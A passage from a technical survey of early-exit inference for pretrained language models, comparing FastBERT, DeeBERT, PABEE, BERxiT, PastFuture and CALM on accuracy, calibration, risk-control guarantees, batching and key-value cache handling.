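Because existing work had concentrated on BERT, Liu, Zhao and colleagues later studied other pre-trained models in *An Empirical Study on Adaptive Inference for Pretrained Language Model* (2023).

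### What distillation and early exit each contribute

FastBERT combines self-distillation with adaptive inference, and Liu and colleagues tested it on two datasets with each one removed in turn. Without self-distillation, the students train on the labels during fine-tuning, together with the teacher. Without adaptive inference, the model runs every text through the same number of layers.

| Version | Book Review | Yelp.P |
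|---|---|---|
| FastBERT, Speed 0.2 | 86.98 (2.23×) | 95.90 (4.12×) |
| FastBERT, Speed 0.7 | 85.69 (6.01×) | 94.67 (7.90×) |
| No self-distillation, Speed 0.2 | 86.22 (2.19×) | 95.55 (5.22×) |
| No self-distillation, Speed 0.7 | 85.02 (5.08×) | 94.54 (9.18×) |
| All texts stop after layer 6 | 86.42 (1.95×) | 95.18 (1.95×) |
| All texts stop after layer 2 | 82.88 (5.87×) | 93.11 (5.87×) |

(For FastBERT on Yelp.P at Speed 0.2, the paper prints a cost of 52,783 million FLOPs, more than twice that of BERT. The speedup of 4.12 fits 5,278 million, so the last digit appears to be a misprint.)

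On Book Review, self-distillation improves both accuracy and speedup at both thresholds. On Yelp.P, it raises accuracy by 0.35 and 0.13 points but lowers the speedup from 5.22 to 4.12 times and from 9.18 to 7.90 times. Liu and colleagues conclude that FastBERT does worse without self-distillation at almost the same speedup. The Yelp.P figures don't establish this, because the speedups all differ. A straight line between FastBERT's two results gives an accuracy of about 95.4% at the amount of computation the undistilled version uses at Speed 0.2, where the undistilled version scored 95.55%. FastBERT's true curve may well lie above that line, so the Yelp.P results are best read as a tie.

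The test also changes two things at once. Without self-distillation, the students learn from labels rather than the teacher's probabilities, and the backbone presumably trains with them instead of staying frozen. Either change could explain the difference.

The evidence for adaptive inference is stronger. At about a sixfold speedup on Book Review, FastBERT reaches 85.69% accuracy, compared with 82.88% when every text stops after layer 2. On Yelp.P, FastBERT at Speed 0.7 is faster and 1.6 points more accurate than the two-layer version.

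The fixed versions also help to explain FastBERT's lead over DistilBERT. On Book Review, stopping every text after layer 6 gives 86.42%, while the six-layer DistilBERT scores 83.31% with about the same amount of computation. Most of FastBERT's advantage at that level therefore doesn't depend on exiting earlier for easier texts, and may reflect a weak Chinese version of DistilBERT. Yelp.P is a better test of what early exit adds, because the two six-layer models are almost level there, at 95.18% and 95.31%. With a speedup of about 4, FastBERT scores 95.90% on Yelp.P and the three-layer DistilBERT scores 93.23%.

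### When a confident answer is wrong

FastBERT's exit rule depends on a hypothesis that Liu and colleagues state as "the Lower the Uncertainty, the Higher the Accuracy". They checked it on Book Review for the first student, the sixth student and the teacher, sorting each classifier's answers by uncertainty and computing the accuracy in each range. For all three, answers with lower uncertainty were more often correct.

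The students were more accurate than the teacher at the same level of uncertainty. The teacher is still the best classifier overall because most of its answers have low uncertainty, while the students' answers are spread almost evenly over the whole uncertainty range.

This evidence comes from a single dataset, and the conditions were probably easier than in normal use because the check seems to have included every review at every classifier. When FastBERT is running, the sixth student classifier receives only the reviews that the first five classified with too much uncertainty to exit, and its confident predictions may be less reliable on those.

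Even when the hypothesis holds on average, a classifier can still make many confident mistakes. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 95% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.95 are correct. An overconfident classifier is right less often than its probabilities imply. *SQUAD* (2026), which proposes a different exit rule, describes poor calibration as a general weakness of confidence thresholds.

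Suppose the first student labels 1,000 reviews, each with a probability of 0.95. Their uncertainty is 0.29, so at Speed 0.3 they all exit there, and the operator sees the same speedup however many of the labels are wrong. If the student is well calibrated, about 50 are wrong. If it is overconfident and right only 85% of the time, 150 are wrong, and no later layer can correct them.

The teacher would have made some of these mistakes too, so early exits don't account for all of them. Accuracy falls below BERT's only because of inputs that a student gets wrong and the teacher would have got right. On LCQMC at Speed 0.8, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, so at least 9% of the inputs must have been of this kind.

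*Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) measured overconfidence in a 24-layer BERT-large with exit classifiers. The task was QNLI, part of GLUE, in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The first three classifiers mostly gave probabilities near 0.5, but the fourth gave the wrong class a probability above 0.7 on about 12% of the inputs. That is a sizeable share, though 0.7 is a lenient threshold. With two classes, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to an uncertainty of 0.88, so FastBERT would accept such an answer only with a Speed above 0.88. At stricter settings, the share of wrong exits would be smaller.

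Overconfidence does more damage when the inputs change after the operator has chosen the threshold. Bajpai and Hanawal tested this by adding increasing amounts of noise to the images given to a captioning model. With BEEM, an older exit method, the model spent less computation on noisier images, when ideally it would spend more. Its speedup in elapsed time rose from 1.60 to 1.82 between the lowest and highest noise levels, while a standard score for caption quality fell by 21%, compared with 10% for the full model. Bajpai and Hanawal's own method multiplies the classifier's confidence by a learned estimate of its reliability and keeps adjusting the threshold during use. Its score also fell by only 10%, although it too became faster as the noise increased.

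One remedy is to calibrate the exit classifiers. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) does something similar for images, converting each confidence value into a measured accuracy and using that to decide whether to stop. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues argue that calibration is not enough. When they deliberately made the exit classifiers of a calibrated image network overconfident, the network became more accurate for the same amount of computation.

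They explain that calibration concerns only whether the current answer is right, while a good decision to stop also depends on what the later classifiers would answer. Stopping is correct if the current answer is right or if every later answer would be wrong. A well-calibrated classifier has low confidence on an input that the network cannot classify correctly at any depth, so the exit rule sends that input through all the remaining layers without getting a correct answer.

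Kubaty and colleagues therefore trained a small additional network at each exit to predict whether stopping is the right decision. This network uses the five highest class probabilities at that exit and the probabilities that earlier exits gave to the same classes. On Tiny ImageNet, with half of the full computation, a ResNet-34 scored 62.4% with ordinary confidence thresholds, 63.0% after calibration and 64.1% with the additional networks. These networks increased the computation by about 0.001%.

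This seems likely to help on the Amazon reviews, where FastBERT runs nearly all its layers and reaches an accuracy of about 65%. However, Kubaty and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and star ratings, unlike their image classes, have neighbouring labels that overlap.

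## Other rules for deciding when to stop

FastBERT stops at the first exit classifier whose answer has low enough uncertainty. Some other exit rules for BERT check whether several classifiers agree, or use a trained component to predict whether the current answer is right. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022) groups exit rules into confidence-based, ensemble-based and learning-based. The systems also differ in how they train their exit classifiers, which can affect accuracy more than the exit rule does.

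### Confidence at a single exit

Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *DeeBERT*, use almost the same rule as FastBERT but with simpler exit classifiers, each a single linear layer. The model processes a text as follows:

1. Run layer i and compute the class probabilities pᵢ of its exit classifier.
2. If H(pᵢ) < S, return that classifier's answer and stop.
3. Otherwise, go on to layer i + 1. The last layer answers any text that reaches it.

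H is the entropy that BranchyNet uses, without FastBERT's division by log N, and S is a threshold that the operator sets.

Xin and colleagues measured elapsed time on the GLUE test sets, with BERT-base processing one text at a time. On SST-2, DeeBERT took 40% less time and lost 0.6 points of accuracy. On MNLI, it lost 0.8 points when it took 25% less time and 3.9 points when it took 37% less. Texts rarely left at exits that were no better than earlier ones, such as the exit after layer 11.

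A threshold on entropy works badly if the classifiers are overconfident. Schwartz, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, tried to correct this by calibrating the exits. They attached four classifiers to the 24-layer BERT-large, after layers 1, 5, 13 and 24, and divided each class score by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

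A text exits when the highest of these probabilities reaches the threshold. Schwartz and colleagues chose the temperature T that made the probabilities best fit the labels of a development set. If a review scores 3 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", a temperature of 1 gives "positive" a probability of 0.95, and a temperature of 2 gives it 0.82. The answer is the same at both temperatures, but with a threshold of 0.9 the review would exit at a temperature of 1 and continue at a temperature of 2.

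In a two-class task, one temperature shared by all the exits can't improve the decision about when to stop. It keeps the texts in the same order of confidence, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. Calibration can do more if each exit has its own temperature or there are more than two classes.

On AG News, Schwartz and colleagues' model took 80% less time than BERT-large and stayed within half a point of its accuracy. On IMDB film reviews, it took 40% less time. On MNLI, the early exits were slightly better than truncated versions of BERT-large at medium speeds and worse at high speeds.

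The temperature corrects confidence on average, not for each class. The classifier that used the least compute was still overconfident about business news and positive reviews, and underconfident when one sentence implied another. With a single threshold, the exits therefore accept more wrong predictions for some labels than for others.

Confidence also corresponds poorly to how easy people would consider a text. At the first exit, its correlation with text length was below 0.2 in absolute value on all five datasets. Its correlation with human annotators' agreement on the label was 0.14 on SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI, and 0.08 on MNLI itself.

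In *BERxiT*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021) studied two tasks in which BERT decides whether two texts mean the same thing: QQP and MRPC, which has pairs of sentences from the news. They found that the more words and phrases a pair shared, the more confident the lower classifiers were in answering "same" and the less confident in answering "different". This relationship was strongest at layers 2 and 3 on QQP and at layers 4 and 5 on MRPC, and weakened in later layers. BERT could therefore exit early with the wrong answer when two questions use the same words to ask different things.

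### Agreement between successive exits

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, proposed a rule that ignores confidence. Their system, PABEE (patience-based early exit), has a linear classifier after every layer and counts how many times in a row the answer has stayed the same:

cntᵢ = cntᵢ₋₁ + 1 if classifiers i and i − 1 choose the same class
cntᵢ = 0 if they choose different classes

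The count starts at 0 at the first classifier, and the model stops when the count reaches t, a whole number called the patience. If the count never reaches t, the last layer gives the answer.

Suppose that the first four classifiers of a two-class model give these results for a text:

| Layer | Answer | Probability of that answer | Entropy | PABEE's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0 |
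| 2 | B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 4 | B | 0.85 | 0.42 | 2 |

With an entropy threshold of 0.2, DeeBERT stops at layer 1 and outputs A. With a patience of 2, PABEE stops at layer 4 and outputs B, regardless of how confident the first classifier was. The three extra layers prevent a mistake if B is correct, but if A is correct, PABEE uses four times as many layers as DeeBERT and gets the answer wrong.

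PABEE can also handle regression, where the output is a number and has no class probabilities. One example is STS-B, the GLUE task of rating how similar two sentences are. The count then goes up whenever two successive outputs differ by less than a set amount. (The printed formula omits the absolute value, so any fall in the output would count as agreement.)

With a patience of t, a text can't leave before layer t + 1, which limits the speedup. Zhou and colleagues used a patience of 6 in their main tests, so every text went through at least 7 of the 12 layers, and the speedup could not exceed about 1.7. A text that leaves at layer 7 gets the answer the first classifier gave, and the next six layers only confirm it. A lower patience saves more computation, but classifiers that are little better than chance can agree by accident. The patience also has to be a whole number, so the operator has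 only a few speeds to choose from.

### Does agreement make the answers better?

Zhou and colleagues claim that PABEE makes a model more accurate as well as faster. Most of their evidence comes from ALBERT, a variant of BERT whose layers all share one set of parameters. On MRPC, ALBERT's error rate rose after the tenth layer while its entropy kept falling, so the model became more confident as it became less accurate. Stopping once the answer stays the same from layer to layer might avoid some of these late mistakes.

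With a patience of 6, PABEE raised ALBERT-base's average score on the GLUE development sets from 84.4 to 85.1, and on the test sets from 80.4 to 80.9. The speedup was 1.57, which corresponds to about 7.6 layers per text. On BERT-base, PABEE lowered the development score on MNLI from 84.5 to 83.6 and on SST-2 from 92.1 to 92.0, with a speedup of 1.62. Zhou and colleagues suspect that BERT's middle layers adapt poorly to exit classifiers because pre-training never connected them to an output.

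They also offer a theorem for tasks with two classes. Suppose a model has n classifiers, the last one is wrong with probability p, and each of the others is wrong with probability q. PABEE is then more accurate than the last classifier alone if

n − t < (1 / 2q)ᵗ · (p / q) − p

Take 12 classifiers, with q = 0.2 and p = 0.1. With a patience of 3, the left side is 9 and the right side about 7.7, so the condition fails. With a patience of 4, the two sides are 8 and about 19.4, so it holds. (The appendix gives a slightly different bound, which leads to the same minimum patience in this example.)

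The proof assumes that the classifiers make their mistakes independently. Five classifiers that are each wrong on 20% of texts would all be wrong on the same text about once in 3,000 texts if their mistakes were independent, but once in five if they always made the same mistakes. The DeeBERT paper tried combining several layers at an exit and gained little, because the layers' predictions were "usually highly correlated". But Schwartz and colleagues calculated that always choosing the correct classifier that needs the least computation would beat BERT-large by 1.8 to 6.9 points, so the lower exits must get some texts right that the last layer gets wrong.

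Zhou and colleagues' own simulation suggests that the assumption is too generous. Simulated classifiers with independent mistakes did best with a patience of about 3, whereas the real ALBERT needed 6 or 7. They attribute the difference to the simulated classifiers all being equally accurate. Shared mistakes would also raise the patience needed, because each additional agreement would be weaker evidence.

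Training with exit classifiers may account for part of ALBERT's improvement. The ordinary ALBERT in the comparison was trained without them, and *BERxiT* found that training with exits could also improve ALBERT's last classifier, at least on small datasets. However, PABEE's accuracy peaked at a patience of 6 or 7 and fell when the same model used higher settings, so the exit rule probably contributes too.

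The other claim is that agreement makes a model harder to mislead. Zhou and colleagues attacked ALBERT with TextFooler, the word-swapping program that Xu and colleagues later used on compressed models. These are the accuracies under attack, in per cent:

| Model | SNLI | MNLI (two test sets) | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 5.5 | 9.8 / 7.9 | 7.3 |
| With a confidence threshold | 9.2 | 15.4 / 13.8 | 11.4 |
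| With PABEE | 19.3 | 30.2 / 25.6 | 18.1 |

Changing the answers of several classifiers in a row is harder for an attacker than changing one. Even so, PABEE was wrong on at least seven inputs in ten under attack by TextFooler, which needed only 7% to 10% more queries than against plain ALBERT on Yelp and MNLI, and 29% more on SNLI. Zhou and colleagues did not test an attack designed for the patience rule. Their results also cover only attacks meant to cause wrong answers, and Coalson and colleagues later showed that PABEE is not robust to inputs designed to slow it down.

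### Predicting whether an exit is right

BERxiT trains a small component to estimate whether the current answer is correct. Its input is hᵢ, the vector of the classification token after layer i:

uᵢ = σ(c · hᵢ + b)

Here c is a vector of trained weights, b is a trained constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Inference stops at layer i when uᵢ is above a threshold. All the layers share the same c and b, so the component adds almost no computation. During training, the target for uᵢ is 1 if the exit classifier at layer i predicted the correct label and 0 otherwise. For regression, the target is 1 − tanh(|error|), which is close to 1 when the output is nearly right.

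On QNLI and QQP, this predictor gave better accuracy than stopping every text at the same layer, and Xin and colleagues describe its results as comparable to those of a confidence threshold. To reach 98% of BERT's score on STS-B, it used an average of 4.6 layers per text, while PABEE used 5.0. Xin and colleagues estimated the PABEE figure from a graph, so the difference may not be real.

The predictor learns from the training texts, on which the exit classifiers are probably right more often than on new ones. It could therefore overestimate the classifiers' accuracy on new texts. A text that no layer can classify correctly also still runs through the whole network, a weakness that Kubaty and colleagues found in calibrated confidence too.

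### Using past layers and estimates of later ones

An exit classifier normally uses the output of a single layer. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Global Past-Future Early Exit Method for Accelerating Inference*, give it more to work with. Their system, PastFuture, still stops when entropy falls below a threshold, but it computes the probabilities differently. Write sᵢ for the classification token's vector after layer i. At each exit, the model takes four steps:

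1. It joins the vectors s₁ to sᵢ and reduces them to one vector, s_past.
2. For every later layer j, a small trained network estimates the vector ŝⱼ that the layer would produce, using only sᵢ. The model combines these estimates into s_future.
3. It computes a weight α between 0 and 1 from s_past and blends the two vectors: z = α · s_past + (1 − α) · s_future.
4. It turns z into class probabilities p and stops if H(p) < τ.

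During training, all the layers run, so the real sⱼ is available as a target. The loss for each estimate ŝⱼ is 1 minus its cosine similarity to sⱼ, so the loss is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction.

The model computes the estimates from sᵢ, so they can't add information that sᵢ lacks. They can only put the information in sᵢ into a form that is easier to classify. Their effect was small in Liao and colleagues' tests on the GLUE development sets. Adding them to the current layer's output raised the average score from 83.7 to 84.0 at a speedup of about 2, measured in layers, and from 80.5 to 81.2 at a speedup of about 3. The larger gain at the higher speedup makes sense because a text that exits earlier misses more layers.

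Using the past layers helped more on MNLI. At about twofold speedup, development accuracy was 82.0% with the current layer alone, 82.1% with the estimates added and 83.3% for the full system. Accuracy depended heavily on how the model combined the layers, and was only 71.3% when Liao and colleagues took a majority vote among the exits' answers.

### Training exits that share layers

A classifier after layer 2 and the classifier after layer 12 both depend on layers 1 and 2. The early classifier needs those layers to produce vectors that already separate the classes, while the final one needs the vectors to keep information that the next ten layers can use, even if it doesn't help classify the text yet.

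The simplest approach is to add up all the classifiers' losses and train everything together, as Schwartz and colleagues did. Layer 1 then receives gradients from every classifier, while the last layer receives them from only one. In their tests, the final classifier became slightly less accurate on some datasets, mostly SST and MNLI. The first exit was also much less accurate than a classifier at the same depth in a model trained for that exit alone.

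PABEE and PastFuture give deeper classifiers more weight:

L = (1·L₁ + 2·L₂ + … + 12·L₁₂) / 78

The final classifier accounts for 15% of the total weight and the first for about 1%, compared with 8% each if the weights were equal. This protects the final classifier's accuracy while letting the early layers adapt to their exits. Liao and colleagues also froze some layers at random during training, the lowest ones most often, to preserve what BERT had learned in pre-training.

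Like FastBERT, DeeBERT avoids the conflict by freezing the fine-tuned backbone and final classifier before training the other exits. Unlike FastBERT's students, these exits learn from the labels.

Freezing the backbone greatly reduces DeeBERT's accuracy at high speeds, because the early exits have to use features that were not trained for them. PastFuture without its past and future vectors uses the same entropy rule as DeeBERT, and it scored 82.0% on MNLI at about twice BERT's speed. When Liao and colleagues ran DeeBERT at a similar speed, it scored 74.4%. One score is from the development set and the other is from the test set, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than seven points. The difference in training probably explains most of it. Adding the past and future vectors raised PastFuture's score by only another 1.3 points.

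BERxiT alternates between the two objectives. In odd-numbered steps, training minimises only the final classifier's loss, and in even-numbered steps it minimises the sum of all the losses. Compared with always using the sum, this made the later exits more accurate and the earliest ones less so. The overall trade-off between accuracy and computation was better, especially on small datasets. For RoBERTa and ALBERT, the two methods gave similar results on the larger datasets. (RoBERTa has BERT's structure but different pre-training.)

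FastBERT's self-distillation trains the exits on a different target but with the same frozen features. Xin and colleagues tried it on larger models and found the results unstable. With BERT-large on MRPC and RoBERTa-large on SST-2 and MNLI, the exits stopped improving after the first few layers, and most were considerably worse than with alternating training. FastBERT's published results are all for BERT-base.

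A larger exit classifier can partly make up for unsuitable features. *ACL* (2026), a method for fine-tuning BERT with and without exits, uses a small self-attention step in each exit because this made the intermediate layers more accurate than a linear classifier did. FastBERT's exits are similar.

Some of the problem comes from pre-training. Xin and colleagues cut BERT-large down to its first 12 layers, attached one classifier and fine-tuned it, so that no other exit could interfere. The shortened model scored 5.9 points lower than the 12-layer BERT-base on MRPC and 4.0 points lower on QNLI. During pre-training, BERT-large's twelfth layer had only produced vectors for the next layer, whereas BERT-base's had produced final outputs. Xin and colleagues suggest adding exits during pre-training.

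### Comparing the published results

MNLI and SST-2 are the tasks these papers most often share. The table gives the full model's accuracy, then the accuracy with early exits, and the speedup in brackets. For MNLI, it uses the set whose texts come from the same sources as the training data.

| System and model | GLUE sets | Speedup in | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT, BERT-base | Test | Time | 83.9 → 83.1 (1.33×) | 93.6 → 93.0 (1.67×) |
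| PABEE, BERT-base | Development | Time, apparently | 84.5 → 83.6 (1.62×) | 92.1 → 92.0 (1.62×) |
| PABEE, ALBERT-base | Development | Time, apparently | 84.6 → 85.1 (1.57×) | 92.8 → 93.0 (1.57×) |
| BERxiT, BERT-base | Test | Layers | 84.6 → 83.8 (1.59×) | 93.5 → 91.6 (2.86×) |
| PastFuture, BERT-base | Test | Layers | 84.6 → 83.3 (1.96×) | 93.5 → 92.8 (2.02×) |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods. Zhou and colleagues report development scores and one speedup averaged over several tasks, while the others report test scores and a speedup for each task. Skipping a given share of the layers may not save the same share of time. The BERxiT paper reports scores as whole percentages of the original BERT's published results, so its accuracies here are approximate. Its classification results also use a confidence threshold instead of the trained predictor to decide when to stop, so they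 mainly show the effect of alternating training. Schwartz and colleagues used BERT-large and a smaller version of the SST data, and Liu and colleagues tested FastBERT on neither task.

Liao and colleagues ran three of the systems on BERT-base themselves and measured every speedup in layers. They also fine-tuned BERT's first six and first four layers as fixed models. The averages cover seven GLUE test sets, counting MNLI's two sets separately:

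| System | MNLI at about 2× | SST-2 at about 2× | Average at about 2× | Average at about 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model with six or four layers | 80.8 | 91.0 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| DeeBERT | 74.4 | 90.2 | 78.3 | 71.8 |
| PABEE | 79.8 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 76.6 |
| PastFuture | 83.3 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 79.7 |

(The paper prints an average of 74.7 for DeeBERT at twofold speedup, but its own scores for the separate tasks average 78.3.)

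At both speeds, cutting off BERT's upper layers gave a higher average score than DeeBERT or PABEE. Deciding separately for each text did not make up for the weaker exit classifiers. On ALBERT, however, PABEE beat the fixed models by 1.0 and 0.6 points. Liao and colleagues designed the winning system and may have tuned it more carefully than the others. They also tested at higher speeds than the other two papers focused on, and PABEE can't reach a twofold speedup with a patience of 6 or 7, where it worked best.

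PastFuture's advantage shrinks when it is compared with a well-trained static model such as BERT-of-Theseus. On four GLUE tasks, at about twice BERT's speed, PastFuture averages 86.6 and BERT-of-Theseus 86.2, so an operator who needs only one speed would gain little accuracy from PastFuture.

### Newer rules and guarantees on error

Most later work on encoders combines these ideas or improves the estimate of certainty. According to *DE³-BERT* (2024), the 2022 system PCEE-BERT uses both confidence and patience. *DE³-BERT* objects that earlier rules examine each text in isolation, so it also measures how far a text's vector lies from a typical vector for each class. *BEEM* (2025) treats the exit classifiers as a group of experts, and *Improving Prediction Certainty Estimation for Reliable Early Exiting via Null Space Projection* (2025) proposes a geometric estimate of certainty.

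A better estimate does not limit the number of mistakes. The usual practice is to try several thresholds on a development set and choose one whose error looks acceptable, but the error may be higher on new texts. Risk control methods add a margin to account for this.

*Fast yet Safe* (2024) defines two kinds of error that an operator might want to limit. If λ is the exit threshold and ℓ is a measure of loss, they are:

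Performance gap: E[ ℓ(early answer, correct label) − ℓ(full model's answer, correct label) ]
Inconsistency: E[ ℓ(early answer, full model's answer) ]

E is the average over texts, and the early answer depends on λ. If a full model is right on 84% of texts, limiting the performance gap to one percentage point keeps accuracy at 83% or more. Measuring inconsistency requires no labels, so an operator can use its own past traffic. Both measures compare the early-exit model with the full one, so neither counts mistakes that both models make.

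Conformal risk control is one way to choose the threshold. The operator runs n calibration texts through the model and finds the average loss R(λ) at each threshold. If the loss for one text lies between 0 and 1, the method accepts thresholds that satisfy

(n · R(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest average loss the operator will tolerate. The operator then picks the fastest of these. With 1,000 calibration texts and a limit of 2%, the early answer may differ from the full model's on at most 19 texts, not 20. On new texts, the expected loss will then be no higher than 2%, whatever the model and however badly calibrated its exits are.

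*SAFE-KD* (2026) applies this method to image networks and sets a separate threshold for each exit. It aims to limit the error among the inputs that leave at each exit, which is stricter than limiting the error over all inputs. For example, an exit that takes 10% of the inputs and gets 20% of them wrong adds only two percentage points to the overall error.

The guarantee holds only if a stricter threshold never increases the loss and the new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration texts. Overthinking can break the first condition, because a text may get the right answer at layer 4 and a wrong one at layer 6. Exchangeable roughly means that the new inputs and the calibration texts come from the same source in no particular order. This condition can fail if customers start writing about different topics or if someone writes inputs to mislead the model. Even when both conditions hold, the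 guarantee limits only the average error, not the number of layers a text may use.

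## Whether the savings survive on real hardware and in text generation

Many of the speedups reported for FastBERT and similar models are reductions in arithmetic operations (FLOPs) or layers, not in seconds. Liu and colleagues point out that a model's FLOPs are the same on an ordinary processor, a graphics processor (GPU) or a TPU. That makes models easier to compare, but FLOPs don't measure how long a request will take. A GPU also spends time fetching each layer's weights from memory, and it usually handles many inputs at once. If those inputs need different numbers of layers, much of the saving in FLOPs may not reduce the running time.

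### A batch in which one input needs every layer

A batch is a group of inputs that the model processes together. FastBERT removes each input from the batch as soon as it exits. Suppose four reviews exit after layers 2, 3, 3 and 12. They pass through a total of 20 layers, compared with 48 in BERT. At 1,856 million FLOPs for a layer and its exit classifier, the batch takes 37,120 million FLOPs instead of BERT's 87,140 million, a 2.3-fold reduction.

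The GPU still has to run all twelve layers one after another. It runs layers 1 and 2 on four reviews, layer 3 on three, and layers 4 to 12 on one. If a layer's running time were proportional to the number of reviews, the speedup in time would also be 2.3. If a layer took as long for one review as for four, the exit tests would make the batch slightly slower than in BERT.

Real hardware falls somewhere in between. In an invented example, each layer takes 0.7 milliseconds whatever the batch size, plus 0.1 for each review. BERT then takes 12 × 1.1 = 13.2 milliseconds. With early exits, the layers take 2 × 1.1 + 1.0 + 9 × 0.8 = 10.4 milliseconds, and twelve exit tests at 0.05 each bring the total to 11.0, so the speedup in time is 1.2.

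Early exits can still cut the average wait per review from 13.2 milliseconds to 5.0 if the server sends each answer as soon as it is ready. This advantage disappears if the software returns the whole batch together, because the first three answers are then delayed until the fourth is ready.

The problem does not affect DeeBERT's and BranchyNet's published times because both systems processed one input at a time, but a busy server can rarely do that. Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, timed the text-generating model Llama-2-70B on a recent Nvidia GPU. One step took 25.4 milliseconds with 16 requests and 28.1 with 47, so nearly tripling the number of requests added about a tenth to the time. The GPU spent most of the step reading the model's weights, which it does once for the whole batch.

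BERT should keep more of its savings than Llama did. Each request in the Llama test added only one token per step, while BERT can process a 128-token review at once, so arithmetic takes up a larger share of BERT's running time. A server can also refill its batches after some inputs exit. The system E3 does this by grouping the inputs that continue, so the later layers run on full batches, but some inputs then have to wait for others to arrive.

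### The cost of testing and of unused layers

FastBERT's exit classifier needs about 2.5% of a layer's FLOPs, but it can take a larger share of the time. A program normally sends instructions to a GPU well in advance. If the next instruction depends on which inputs have just exited, the GPU has to wait while the program checks. DREX, a system by Liu, Alexander and colleagues, avoids this wait by planning its steps from slightly outdated exit counts. This produced a gain of 8–11% on a model with 70 billion parameters and 34–69% on two smaller ones.

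The exit test takes more computation in a model that generates text, because its classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary. One test on Llama-3.1-8B reads weights equal to 6.5% of the whole model, so testing after every one of its 32 layers would read about twice as many weights as the model contains. On Llama-2-70B, one test reads only 0.4%.

Such overheads can cancel the saving. In *vSkipper*, Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki (2026) timed FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B with small trained routers that decide which layers each token skips. This method is related to early exit, but a token can skip a middle layer and still use later ones. FlexiDepth skipped 8 of the 32 layers on average, yet generated text 21.0% more slowly than the original model with one request at a time and 14.6% more slowly with eight. The routers' overhead outweighed the saving with one request. With eight,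 a layer still had to run if any token needed it.

As with FastBERT, the layers that most inputs skip still take up memory. Kumar, Nag and colleagues (2025) found in *HELIOS* that 74% of the tokens from OPT-1.3B, an older text-generating model, exited after layer 6 and another 5% after layer 12. The other 21% needed all 24 layers. On average, a token used about ten layers.

HELIOS loads only the layers that recent requests have mostly used. If too many tokens fall below the confidence threshold, it loads the rest or switches to another model. Loading fewer layers freed enough memory for batches 3.7 times as large on average. When Kumar and colleagues tuned the system for each goal separately, throughput rose by a factor of 1.48 and energy efficiency by a factor of only 1.10. Some of these gains come from choosing between models, because the baseline used one fixed model. HELIOS also lets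 some tokens exit below the threshold, because the full OPT-6.7B would have chosen the same token as the first exit at least 85% of the time.

### Missing keys and values

BERT processes a text once and gives one answer. A text-generating model runs its layers again for every new token, so its cost also grows with the length of the output, which some attacks try to increase. To avoid repeating work, it stores two vectors for each earlier token at each layer, a key and a value. Attention compares a query vector q from the current token with all the stored keys, and uses the results to average the values:

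output = softmax(q · Kᵀ / √d) · V

The rows of K and V are the keys and values of the earlier tokens, and d is the length of a key. Layer i computes the key and value of token s from the previous layer's output:

kᵢ(s) = Aᵢ · hᵢ₋₁(s) and vᵢ(s) = Bᵢ · hᵢ₋₁(s)

Here hᵢ₋₁(s) is the token's vector after layer i − 1, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are weights that belong to layer i.

Suppose token 10 exits after layer 4 of 32 and token 11 needs all 32 layers. At layer 5, the model can still compute token 10's key and value, because they depend only on layer 4's output. At layer 6, they depend on token 10's output from layer 5, which was never computed. The same problem occurs at every higher layer and for every later token that reaches these layers.

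*River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) describes two simple solutions that restrict what the model can do. D-LLM hides a token from any layer where its key and value are missing, which removes context the model may need. SkipDecode never lets a token use more layers than the one before it. This avoids gaps, but a difficult word late in a sentence can't have more layers than an easy one before it.

### Copying the last vector upward

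*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM; Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) approximates the vectors missing after an early exit. If a token exits after layer 4, its vector h₄ replaces h₅, h₆ and all the later ones. Each skipped layer still uses its own weights to compute a key and a value from h₄, but skips its other computations for that token.

Schuster and colleagues tested the copying separately from the exit rule, using an 8-layer version of the model T5 to summarise news articles. An oracle let each token exit at the first layer whose prediction matched the last layer's, so only the copied vectors could alter the text. Tokens used 1.53 layers on average, and the summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, against 38.32 for the full model. When they copied the finished keys and values instead of the vector, the score fell to 23.02. Later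 layers could evidently use an outdated vector, but not keys and values made by another layer's weights.

Schuster and colleagues tried three confidence measures in place of the oracle: the gap between the two highest token probabilities, the similarity between a token's vectors at successive layers, and a small trained classifier. The overall speedup was up to about threefold, which they describe both as less computation and as faster inference.

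Mistakes can also spread in text generation, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Schuster and colleagues changed single tokens at different positions and found that early changes did more damage to the whole text. They therefore made the threshold stricter at the start:

λ′ = 0.9 · λ + 0.1 · exp(−τ · t / N), limited to between 0 and 1

where λ is the basic threshold, t is the token's position, N is the maximum length and τ sets how quickly the threshold falls. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, it starts at 0.82 and ends at about 0.72. They chose λ on calibration texts so that, with a probability such as 95%, the average difference from the full model's output stays within a set limit. This resembles the guarantees for classifiers but covers whole texts.

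### Running the skipped layers later

A model can also run the skipped layers later. *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) describes copying as the usual practice, but Liu, Alexander and colleagues explain that the paper's own system runs an exited token's remaining layers together with the next token of the same text. In the earlier example, layers 5 to 32 would process tokens 10 and 11 at the same time, so both would have exact keys and values.

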